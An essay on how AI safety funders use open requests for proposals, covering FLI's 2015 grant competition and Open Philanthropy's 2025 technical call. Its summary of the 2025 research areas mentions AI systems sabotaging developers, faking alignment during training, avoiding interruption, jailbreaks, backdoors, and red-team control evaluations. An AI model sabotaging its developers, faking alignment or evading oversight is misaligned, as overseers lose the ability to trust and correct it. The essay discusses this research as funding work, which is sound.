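# Open requests for proposals as a way to scale AI safety grantmaking

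## Open calls, bespoke grants and the shortage of grantmakers

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Companies and governments pay for part of it, and philanthropic foundations pay for much of the rest through grants to research groups, universities, policy institutes and individuals. Donors gave the field around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until that November), gave more than $400 million. A small number of foundation staff, called grantmakers, have to find, judge and recommend all of these grants.

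One response to the shortage of grantmakers is the open call, a funding program that publishes its terms and lets anyone eligible apply. An open call that also states the topics or problems the funder wants work on is a request for proposals, or RFP. The usual alternative is the bespoke grant, which a funder's staff find, shape and investigate individually. Whether open calls can ease the shortage depends on how much of the staff's work they remove, and outsiders can't see most of that work.

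### From idea to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how the largest AI safety funder takes a grant from first contact to payment. A staff member, the grant investigator, identifies a person or organization that might deserve money and has an initial conversation with them. If that goes well, the investigator writes a short note to senior colleagues, who say whether the idea merits more work. This early check spares people from drawing up detailed plans that have little chance of funding.

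The next step is the grant investigation, the work staff do between identifying a promising proposal and deciding whether to fund it. The investigator asks what the applicant would do with the money, what could go wrong, and what a smaller or larger grant would buy. A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Investigations of complex or multi-year grants take four to six months. Coefficient doesn't report how many hours its own staff spend, which would be the most useful figure.

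Much of a grantmaker's effort goes into questions that a written proposal can't settle. The 80,000 Hours guide explains that AI safety grantmakers rarely calculate cost-effectiveness formally, and instead rely on rules of thumb, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. They also have to judge people, and because applicants have a reason to flatter themselves, grantmakers seek out former colleagues and neutral experts. In one example from the guide, blended from real cases, an applicant's last project collapsed after they screamed at their subordinates. The applicant then took anger management training and now seems to get along with a new team, and the grantmaker has to decide how much that should count. Grantmakers may also fund only part of a plan, promise more money if the team reaches a milestone, or back the same team for a different project.

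Senior staff then read a fuller write-up and decide, usually within two weeks. The remaining steps are mostly legal and administrative. A partner foundation or a separate Coefficient entity carries out due diligence and pays the grant, and more than 99.5 percent of grants that reach this stage go through. In 2024, the median wait for the money ranged from 22 days for an individual or a US nonprofit to 76 days for a university outside the US. Afterwards, the investigator commonly checks in every six months, and a renewal requires another investigation.

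In an open call, applicants supply at the outset much of the information an investigator would otherwise have to draw out of them. Coefficient allows a proposal from an open application to skip the first stage of this sequence and sometimes go directly to conditional approval. Some calls begin with an expression of interest (EOI), a short application that the funder uses to decide whom to invite to submit a full proposal. The funder cannot tell from either an open application or an EOI whether the applicant is good at running a team.

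The decision depends on the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will make a grant. Open Philanthropy had to reset its bar after the market falls of 2022. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* that staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months in its longtermist programs (those concerned with the long-run future, including AI and pandemics) and divided the list into tiers. They agreed to fund anything at least as good as tier 4, which covered about 40 percent of the money they had given. Adding tier 5 would have brought that to about 70 percent, but they would fund grants at that level only under certain conditions, including that the grant didn't take too long to investigate.

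So grantmakers already had to consider staff time when deciding whether to make a grant. A modest project near the funding bar may be worth funding if a grantmaker can evaluate it in an afternoon, but not if it takes a month. Anything that shortens investigations, including an open call, should make some of those projects worth funding.

### Passive and active grantmaking

Grantmakers distinguish between passive grantmaking, where they evaluate the proposals applicants send in, and active grantmaking, where they decide what work is missing, then find or recruit people to do it and fund them. The distinction goes back at least to *Challenges of Passive Funding* (Karnofsky, 2013), written at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient grew. Karnofsky treated the two as ends of a spectrum and leaned toward the passive end, because he thought a good organization knows its field better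 than a funder does and works harder on its own plan.

Active grantmaking is slow because a grantmaker may spend weeks deciding that nobody is building a certain kind of monitoring tool, for example, and then months looking for a founder. Luke Muehlhauser (2026) says in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it takes far more staff time per dollar than answering proposals or renewing old grants.

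Grantmakers disagree about whether writing an RFP is active or passive grantmaking. Coefficient's technical AI safety team listed it as passive in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS notice for trainees who would work with the team through the fellowship. Other Coefficient grantmakers have counted designing a call as active. An RFP involves both styles, and splitting the task resolves the disagreement. Writing the RFP is active, because the funder has to decide which problems matter and which kinds of project would help, while sorting the replies is passive.

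Writing a request for proposals (RFP) also takes a lot of work before anyone applies. According to MATS, a single section usually requires a time-intensive literature review and the opinions of many outside people. Jake Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, describes spending most of the job on getting better proposals by writing RFPs, pitching research agendas to promising researchers, and steering applicants toward more ambitious plans. A colleague replied to the post that Mendel's RFP sections on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and theory had brought in better proposals than the colleague's own attempt would have. This praise deserves some discount because both grantmakers were trying to hire at the time. Still, it suggests that the quality of proposals depends on the expertise that goes into the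 RFP, and that a funder can't just publish a list of topics and wait.

### How few grantmakers there are

Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient's AI governance team, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell said the figure was low-confidence and took 20 minutes to produce. Including program leaders, advisers and people in related roles raised it to perhaps 70 to 90.

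A newer count comes from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a platform for public grant proposals keeps up to date; the version of November 1, 2026 covers thirteen funders in its summary. Its staff numbers add up to about 140, but they include a share of operations and communications staff, so they don't show that the profession has doubled since March. At Coefficient, for instance, the bulletin counts 75 people, of whom 43 work on AI-focused grant teams. These are the seven funders that expect to give the most:

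| Funder | Expected AI safety giving, 2026 | Full-time staff on AI safety | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | No, but some RFPs |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | No |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 11 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 12 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 10 | Yes |
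| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 2 | Yes |

All of these figures are rough. Manifund warns that many are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. For 2025, the bulletin credits Coefficient with $409 million across 232 public grants, or about $1.8 million per grant. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers a narrower set of programs (technical safety, security and fieldbuilding) and reports $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion on track for 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million in those programs, slightly more than in all of 2025.

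The six funders in the bulletin that take general applications expect to give about $140 million between them in 2026, out of some $1.85 billion, or around 8 percent. Coefficient's own RFPs add to the share of money open to anyone, though the bulletin doesn't break out the amount. Even so, most of the money in AI safety plainly goes to grants that staff seek out. The two funders at the bottom of the table also rely on part-time outside evaluators, twelve at one and fifteen at the other, whose hours aren't included in the staff column.

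Mendel's team offers some evidence that more grantmakers lead to more grants. The team tripled its headcount over about a year and roughly tripled its grants, and it saw no drop in impact per dollar. Its giving rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, with only three grant investigators on staff late that year. If spending rises in proportion to staff, a funder can grow only as fast as it can hire, and Coefficient has struggled to fill its openings.

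Funders can also move more money with the same staff. Coefficient has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, it approved a grant 12 days after the first conversation, giving the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million to start an institute. It also makes much larger grants than before, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization. That one grant is larger than the technical team's total grantmaking in 2025. Dollars per grantmaker is therefore a poor guide to workload. By that measure, an open call that makes hundreds of small grants can look wasteful even when it finds people nobody else would have funded. Despite these changes, Coefficient says staff time is still the main limit on its work.

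### The case for open calls

The most persuasive argument for open calls is that people develop the ideas they think somebody will pay for, so a funder that doesn't publicize its interests never sees many of the projects it would have liked. In 2013, after asking large charities for their best unfunded projects, Karnofsky noticed that they had no detailed plans already written. Every proposal GiveWell had seen from a large organization had been written for a particular funder.

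A funder can prompt proposals just by stating an interest. After GiveWell wrote about meta-research, the study of how to make science work better, a professor asked whether it would like a proposal for a new group in the area. The professor had long wanted to write one but had never found a likely funder. Dario Amodei, then an academic and now the chief executive of Anthropic, also began to develop a project on improving science after learning that a funder might be interested, although nobody had promised any money.

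A funder writes an RFP once, and thousands of people can read it with no extra work for the funder. It can reach researchers whom no grantmaker has met and who would never attend the relevant conferences. Open Philanthropy aimed its 2025 technical call both at experts and at people who had "barely thought about" the topics. An RFP can also be useful to people who don't apply. One reader of Mendel's post used the 2025 call to get newcomers thinking about which experiments they might run.

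Open calls also make proposals easier to evaluate. Bespoke proposals arrive one at a time and in different formats, so the investigator has to compare each one with past grants from memory. Applicants to a call answer the same questions by the same deadline, so a reviewer can quickly reject the hopeless applications and compare similar projects directly. Specialists can review the applications in their own area. In principle, each application to a call takes less work to evaluate as the number of applications grows.

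A single RFP might bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours. An early, larger test of open calls went only moderately well. The FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation that funded work on humanity's long-term prospects, held a three-week open call in early 2022. Beckstead and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* that the fund received more than 1,700 applications and supported 69, for about $26 million. First reviewers thought that a fifth of the applications, some 340, warranted fairly close consideration. The call turned up interesting grants that the staff would not otherwise have known about, but it drew fewer founders of new projects than they had hoped and took a lot of their time. They estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent.

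One of those activities was regranting, in which the fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets to make grants. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, but that comparison leaves out the regrantors' hours. A fair count of evaluator hours would include everyone who works on a program, from writing the call to closing the grants. The open call was also a first attempt, covered everything from AI to space governance, and was judged by staff only four months after launch. A narrower call with a good first filter might do much better.

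A funder considering an open call still needs to know whether it would save evaluators time, after counting the hours spent writing the call and reading all the replies. It also needs to know how much flexibility, and fit with its own priorities, it would give up by choosing among submitted projects.

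## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young, mostly volunteer-run nonprofit with almost no paid staff, issued the first large open call in AI safety. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Elon Musk then donated $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI could hardly have found and investigated dozens of academics one by one, so it released a request for proposals on January 22 (Future of Life Institute, *Grants Timeline*, 2015). Open Philanthropy added money to the competition and published a review of it two years later, which makes this call easier to study than most.

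The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) called for a broad range of research on making AI more robust or beneficial, as opposed to more capable. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far surpassed existing systems. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education. It had about $6 million to award, in project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 and larger grants for research centers. Reviewers were to rate each proposal by its expected positive impact per dollar.

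### Two rounds of review

Applicants had less than six weeks to send a first proposal, which for a project consisted of a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV. FLI's president Max Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applied, asking for about $100 million in total. A panel invited about 75 of them, roughly the strongest quarter, to write full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel met in late June to rank them and adjust budgets. FLI announced the winners on July 1, a little over five months after it released the call.

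The Future of Life Institute chose 37 projects, or about one applicant in eight. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the awards at $7.1 million, against $105 million requested. However, the individual grants listed in the report add up to only $6.7 million, and the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page now gives $6.5 million. Most grants were small, with a median of $125,000, and ten of the 32 research projects received less than $100,000, the bottom of the advertised range. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a center led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and made up more than a fifth of the money.

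FLI never published how many hours the work took. It had 16 reviewers, so each would have read about 19 first-round applications if every application had one reader, and more if some had several. Peer review accounted for at most 2 percent of the $2.9 million that FLI spent in 2015, or less than $60,000. That is very little for 300 applications, but it leaves out the time of the unpaid board members and volunteers who did most of the administration.

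The short first round probably saved the most work. Roughly 225 unsuccessful applicants wrote only about a page each, and reviewers could reject them after reading that page.

### Open Philanthropy's part

Open Philanthropy, then called the Open Philanthropy Project and still part of GiveWell, followed the competition from the start to see whether good proposals would go unfunded, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's program officer for global catastrophic risks, read first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded, and around May Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the June meeting and focused on the proposals that extra money would affect. They settled on $1,186,000,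 enough to fund all the proposals the panel had rated strongest.

Using another funder's call in this way saves work. Open Philanthropy didn't have to write the call or recruit most of the reviewers, and at the last stage it could consider only the proposals whose outcome was still uncertain.

Open Philanthropy's staff also changed some of the results. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten of them did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced otherwise. About half of the other finalists won grants, a slightly higher rate, but the difference means little with only ten proposals. More important, reviewers had been about to reject several proposals in the first round that the panel later judged worth funding. The one-page summaries were quick to read but evidently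 gave reviewers too little information in some cases.

Lempel mainly helped with budgets. Musk required FLI to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. One-year projects would use up the first year's money and leave the later years' money unallocated. Lempel helped restructure the budgets of about ten projects to fit, in many cases by spreading a shorter project over a longer period.

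Other problems were harder for outsiders to fix. Some applicants couldn't tell what research was eligible, and others didn't know whether to negotiate with their universities over FLI's 15 percent limit on overhead costs. After the first round, FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. That pushed budgets down, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering dropping out because a long proposal hardly seemed worth writing for a small grant. Those applicants stayed in, but some others from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the rounds. GiveWell suspected this was partly why deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, was underrepresented among the winners.

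There was also some friction between the two funders. FLI was a partner in choosing the grants but was also asking Open Philanthropy for money, so it had a reason to present the proposals favorably. After the first round, FLI gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many proposals were of high quality, based on a poll of reviewers. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals themselves, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the estimate.

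### The 2017 review

The projects had been running for a year and a half when the Open Philanthropy Project's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) appeared. Its judgments come mainly from Lempel and from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. They sorted many of the 37 projects into groups:

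| Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgment |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Good enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the call |
| 6 | Policy and strategy work that it probably would not have funded, some of which might have happened anyway |
| 8 | Work by people or groups in the effective altruism community, who were somewhat likely to do something similar regardless |
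| 2 | A rationality training center and its summer program, both of which it later funded itself |

The groups may overlap, and at least eight projects fall into none of them. The first two rows cover 13 projects, about a third of the total. That seems a respectable match with Open Philanthropy's own preferences for a broad call run by a different organization, but it also means that Open Philanthropy was unenthusiastic about most of the projects or said nothing specific about them.

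The additional money made the most difference to about eight projects, which were below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After their first year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This is mildly encouraging for a funder considering whether to fund lower-ranked proposals. But Open Philanthropy didn't publish a similar count for the other 29 projects, so we can't tell whether projects above the bar did any better. It also thought FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other grants.

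To measure output, Open Philanthropy relied on FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. The count is a little generous, because the publication list in FLI's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) includes a technical report and a working paper, and because a grantee only had to attend a workshop for it to count.

Some of the hoped-for benefits were indirect. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and grantee, pressed the US National Science Foundation to include language similar to FLI's in one of its own calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also thought that publicity around the competition might have contributed to a US military research program on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence that it did.

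All of this is weak evidence about whether the competition worked. Dewey was partly assessing a program he had helped to run, and FLI staff read the review before publication. Open Philanthropy avoided naming most projects, to protect their reputations, so outsiders can't check its verdicts against the research. It had low confidence in many of those verdicts because it hadn't evaluated the projects in depth. It also didn't compare the winners with any other researchers, not even the 40 or so finalists who didn't get grants, some of whom presumably did similar research with other money.

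### Old research under a new label

The most important lesson for later calls concerned relabelling, in which researchers describe work they would have done anyway in a call's terms to win funding. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that nominally addressed safety but in practice continued the applicants' existing research. It had wanted applicants to identify or solve open problems in keeping AI reliable and under control.

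In its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered a hypothetical applicant who wanted to repackage a "usual, relatively mainstream AI research program" for the competition. FLI said it would not fund such "fishing for money", or renew a grant of this kind if it had made one by mistake. This seems to be the earliest written statement in AI safety funding of the worry that applicants will repackage mainstream research to win grants.

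FLI required finalists to explain how their projects fitted into their current research. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for government or corporate funding. A committee was to review each multi-year grant annually and could reduce or end it. Grantees found it harder to plan research and hire people when the money came one year at a time.

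A funder can't tell from any of these measures what the researcher would have done without the grant. An expert in probabilistic inference might argue, sincerely and correctly, that better inference would make AI systems more dependable, but might still have written the same papers on a different grant. The reviewers best qualified to judge the proposal are likely to be specialists in the same area, who may value the work even if it has little to do with safety.

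It is hard to draw a line between safety research and other AI research in FLI's list of grantees' papers. Some are plainly about safety, such as *Safely Interruptible Agents*, on training AI systems in a way that doesn't teach them to avoid being interrupted. Others concern general methods of counting, sampling and classification, and FLI's notes connect them to safety mainly through possible later uses, such as proving that a system will behave as intended. Several of the papers on counting and sampling came from a project led by Stefano Ermon at Stanford. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had cited that project as an example of a promising direction, research on how well AI systems can judge their own confidence. So the papers may be what the funders wanted, or at least a reasonable step toward it.

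Ermon won another FLI grant in 2018, this time for work on value alignment, a central safety topic. Perhaps the first grant helped draw an established machine learning researcher into the field, which was one of the competition's aims. But this is only one case, and it would take far more than 37 grants to determine whether targeted money changes what scientists study.

A more direct check would be to assess each of the grantees' papers. In *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, an outside survey of 2016 research, the reviewer tried to judge whether people unconcerned with safety would have produced each paper anyway. Nobody appears to have done this for the 2015 grantees as a group, or to have published any other assessment of them since Open Philanthropy's.

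### Worth the money, less clearly the time

Lempel believed that taking part did enough good to justify the $1.2 million, but he was less confident that it justified the "substantial" time he had put in. Open Philanthropy didn't report his hours or explain his reasoning. A possible explanation is that FLI would have held the competition anyway, so Lempel's work could only improve it at the margin. He was also responsible for all of Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, and could have spent the time on grants that would not have existed without him.

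Much of that time went into things a call is supposed to settle in advance. Lempel fixed budgets, passed on applicants' confusion and asked for changes to what FLI told them. Open Philanthropy thought that more planning, a slower schedule and advice from people who had run calls in the field would have prevented some of the trouble. If so, part of the work came from doing this for the first time, and a second attempt should have needed less of it.

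In May 2017, a month after the review, Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000, mainly to organize another call for technical research, according to the *Future of Life Institute* page of Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. FLI announced the results of its second round in July 2018. The round was "more narrowly focused" on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna said in Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018).

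In 2018, 181 teams requested a total of $47 million from the Future of Life Institute, and ten of them shared $2 million, according to the institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). Applications were down 40 percent from 2015, but the number of grants had fallen much further, so the institute received 18 applications per grant, up from eight.

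## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical AI safety research

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a much larger call of its own for technical AI safety research, meaning experiments, engineering and theory that aim to keep AI systems reliable and under control. A few months earlier, Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new team to make technical grants, had explained in a forum comment why the funder supported so little of this work. Favaloro wrote that a staff shortage, caused partly by difficulty hiring people with the right expertise, had held back its technical grantmaking for a year or two. But when the staff looked into what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent grants were ready to fund.

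Open Philanthropy had too few good projects to fund, but also too few evaluators to handle many more applications. It hoped the call would bring in proposals good enough to justify the extra reading. Favaloro planned to publish the call after hiring a few junior grantmakers, and then to try to hire more.

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), admitted that the roughly $50 million the organization committed to technical safety research in 2024 was too little. The main reasons he gave were that qualified senior people were hard to hire and that earlier technical grants had produced disappointing results. He thought the organization had been slow to notice that better AI models were making technical research more worthwhile, because researchers could now test specific predictions about risk on real systems. A search for a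 senior outside expert failed, and Favaloro took over the portfolio in late 2024.

The new call asked for ways to make AI safer, while the funder's other recent work in this area was mostly about measuring what AI can do. In 2024 the technical team had spent about $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. A 2024 RFP had covered the real-world effects of large language models. Another RFP, on improving capability evaluations, ran alongside the technical call and closed on April 1, 2025, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter.

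### From a short pitch to a grant

Jake Mendel, a member of the team, announced the call on the forum LessWrong on February 6 with Favaloro and a colleague, Max Nadeau. Applications closed on April 15. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough, according to its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

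Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest (EOI), and Open Philanthropy expected to answer each one within two weeks. An EOI this short takes a few minutes to read, so rejecting a weak idea wastes little time for either side. If 1,000 people had applied and each EOI had taken ten minutes to read, discuss and answer, the work would have taken about 170 hours, or a month of one person's time. A team of this size could not have read 1,000 full proposals.

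Open Philanthropy deliberately gave up some of this saving. It urged people to have a low bar for submitting an EOI, let them submit as many as they liked, and welcomed applicants who weren't sure they would accept a grant, such as an academic who wanted money to start a lab but was still considering a job in industry. The funder described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding, and more EOIs meant more information. But staff would also spend time on some projects that were never going to happen.

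Applicants who passed the first stage sent details of their research plans, organization, timeline and budget. Open Philanthropy thought these details and a short video call would probably be enough to decide on a small grant. For a larger one, staff would want to discuss their biggest concerns further. This matches effort to the money at stake, which matters when the largest typical grant is 100 times the smallest. If every $50,000 project needed as much investigation as a new research institute, few of the small ones would be worth the staff's time.

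The type of grant also affected how applications were reviewed. Open Philanthropy hoped to speed up some requests that covered only research expenses, such as access to AI models or computing power. It would also fund single projects lasting six months to two years, start-up packages for new academic labs, and general support for existing research nonprofits. New organizations faced a higher bar and more due diligence, which seems right because a 300-word pitch and a video call can't show whether someone will run an institute well.

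Staff aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal. If an applicant waited two weeks for a reply and then took the recommended six weeks to write the proposal, the process would take about four months before payment. That is only slightly faster than FLI's five months in 2015, though the call may have saved evaluators time on each application.

### Rolling review and second chances

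FLI's panel had ranked its finalists together at a single meeting. Open Philanthropy reviewed applications as they came in, which spread the reading over several months and let early applicants hear back sooner. But rolling review makes a call less efficient, because an evaluator reading a proposal in March can't compare it with one that will arrive in June and has to guess how good the later proposals will be.

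Some expressions of interest (EOIs) received a "revise and resubmit" reply, which journals use for papers that are promising but not yet good enough. The evaluator explains what is wrong and the applicant rewrites the EOI, which takes the grantmaker less time than shaping the project over several conversations. The grantmaker still has to read these EOIs twice, and the approach only works when the problem can be explained in a short message.

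Open Philanthropy kept the form open until July 15 so that some earlier applicants could try again. In the three months before that date, it also accepted late expressions of interest (EOIs) from other people, but set a high bar for them. It warned that replies would be slower than normal because staff had "mostly moved on to other stages of this project". The same few people were evidently reading the EOIs and investigating the full proposals, so they could reply within two weeks only until work on the full proposals began in earnest. Even if a funder spends less time on each EOI, investigating the full proposals can still occupy its staff for months.

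Full proposals were originally also due by July 15, but Open Philanthropy dropped that deadline so that they would arrive more evenly, and said it would consider proposals into August and September. It expected its bar to rise as staff moved to other projects, so a proposal that would have won a grant in May might have failed in September, even if money was still available. A rising bar is slightly odd for applicants, but it makes sense if staff time is scarcer than money, because later proposals would displace more valuable work.

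The application process was hard to standardize fully. Open Philanthropy limited indirect costs to 10 percent of direct costs. FLI had allowed 15 percent, which left some applicants wondering whether to negotiate. A published limit should remove most of that discussion. But some universities charge no overhead on gifts, so Open Philanthropy offered to route some grants through their gift offices, and its logistics team had to work out the arrangement with each institution. Open Philanthropy also used separate proposal forms for different kinds of grant, and applicants who had chosen the wrong category could receive a form with no place to request salaries.

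### A guide to 21 research areas

Most of the preparation went into describing the research. The call listed 21 research areas in five clusters. A star marked the funder's favorite topics, and a dagger marked topics for which it would have a high bar.

| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Dagger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Testing whether safeguards would stop AI systems that were trying to sabotage their developers |
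| Sophisticated misbehavior in LLMs | 5 | 2 | 0 | Studying whether a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Using a model's internal activity to monitor or steer it |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the chance of bad behavior that is too rare to appear in tests |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Finding new ways to align AI far more capable than people |

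A separate guide to the technical AI safety (TAIS) call, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), explains the areas at much greater length. The copy on LessWrong has an estimated reading time of 58 minutes. A typical entry gives the reasons for funding the area, the requirements for proposals, other features that would improve their chances, and example projects. Open Philanthropy didn't expect anyone to read it all, and told specialists to go straight to the relevant entries and newcomers to start with the risks that motivated the call.

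The eligibility conditions are much narrower than the titles of the research areas. For example, "unlearning" means making a model forget something dangerous, such as how to build a biological weapon. Researchers use the word loosely, and Open Philanthropy noted that existing methods fail to remove the information. Unlearning projects were therefore eligible only if the researchers would test their method against an adversary who has full access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and tries to recover the forgotten information. A reviewer can tell in seconds whether a proposal includes this test.

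The entry on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, is similarly narrow and would exclude a lot of ordinary jailbreak research. Proposals had to concern cases where a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. Cases where it makes something up or misunderstands the task didn't qualify, because Open Philanthropy expected those failures to fade as models improved. It preferred projects on agents, where a goal is easier to demonstrate over many steps, and on failures that happen by accident, without a hostile user.

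The guide gives nearly step-by-step instructions for control evaluations, which test whether an oversight system would still work if the AI inside it were trying to cause harm. A proposal needed a set of tasks that resembled valuable real work but gave the AI an opportunity to do damage, a "blue team" to design a system that would complete the tasks safely, and a "red team" to direct the AI's attempts at sabotage. Applicants could decide the rules for the contest between the teams.

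This kind of detail should help with the relabelling that had worried Open Philanthropy in 2017. The funder specified features that mainstream projects often lack, and warned applicants that it might ask how their work related to the risks described in the call. But a precise guide also gives applicants phrases they can use to relabel their work. An applicant can copy an example project almost word for word. Such a proposal gives reviewers little evidence of whether the applicant has good research judgment or would have done the work anyway, so the conditions are better for screening projects than for screening applicants.

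The guide took a lot of work to write because each section needed reading and outside advice. Even at one week per section, 21 sections would take one person about five months. Open Philanthropy did this work before receiving any EOIs, and it would be worthwhile only if the guide attracted enough good proposals or prevented enough bad ones.

### Eliciting proposals as well as judging them

In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel defends this work by arguing that grantmakers influence which proposals exist, including the best ones. A common view is that they only sort a fixed set of applications into yes and no. If that were true, a grantmaker's skill would hardly matter, because anyone would fund the excellent proposals and a more skilled grantmaker would change only the decisions near the funding bar, where projects are barely worth funding.

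In Mendel's main example, Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel talked to him several times and encouraged bigger plans, and the conversations led to a $1 million grant to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. The two later founded Theorem, a startup that works on formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. Both say they would have been very unlikely to be so ambitious without the grant.

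This is presumably one of Mendel's best cases, chosen for a post meant to recruit grantmakers, and Theorem's success in raising money from investors doesn't show that it has made AI safer. The case also didn't come from the call, since Mendel dated Gross's request to about a year before the post, around the end of 2024. It shows what several conversations with one person can achieve, and a published guide can't provide those. The closest thing to them in the call's design is the "revise and resubmit" reply.

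The colleague who praised Mendel's sections on interpretability and theory offers better evidence about the guide. The colleague wrote that Mendel attracted better proposals in those areas, could evaluate them faster, and was more comfortable defending them to others. As a result, the team made more grants there, across a wider range of topics. The colleague credited Mendel with funding dozens of projects, many by people who otherwise wouldn't have worked on AI safety. If this account is right, the same expertise saves time both by improving the proposals that come in and by speeding up their evaluation.

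### How the topic list steered applicants

The call would therefore work best on subjects the staff already understood. Open Philanthropy described its list of 21 research areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and said it wasn't meant to identify the most important research directions. It would fund some work outside these areas but would prioritize work within them. It also advised anyone choosing between several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger and ideally to pick a starred one.

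The dagger marked three areas. The first was designing new, more transparent kinds of language model, where proposals had to aim for a working model of at least moderate size. The second was conceptual research, which tries to clarify the risks from powerful AI and what would reduce them. The third was "new moonshots", meaning entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

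Open Philanthropy set the highest bar for moonshots, the most unusual ideas, which fits awkwardly with its reasons for the call. One of its two motivations was to find safety techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems. It said that many current techniques would probably break down because they rely on the AI being unable to outsmart people completely, and that it was far from confident that any existing technique would last. These beliefs seem like a reason to be especially keen on new ideas. It did star one area with this aim, the estimation of rare misbehavior from a model's internal structure.

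There is a decent case for this approach. Open Philanthropy called it extremely challenging to reason well about the risks from advanced AI, and this applies to evaluators as much as applicants. Reviewers can check the method of an experiment on an existing model, and others can try to reproduce its result, but a new theory of how to align a superintelligence may offer neither a method to check nor a result to reproduce for years. It is also easy to write 300 plausible words about such a theory. If only one moonshot in 50 is good, and it takes a specialist several days to identify it, a small team could spend the whole call evaluating moonshots and fund one or two.

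Applicants from outside the field were also more likely to succeed with a defined problem. Someone who has spent years attacking and defending machine learning systems can contribute to research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, without first deciding what they think about superintelligence. A topic list can also encourage less popular approaches. In interpretability, Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied tool for identifying the concepts a model uses internally. It starred practical applications because it thought interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods.

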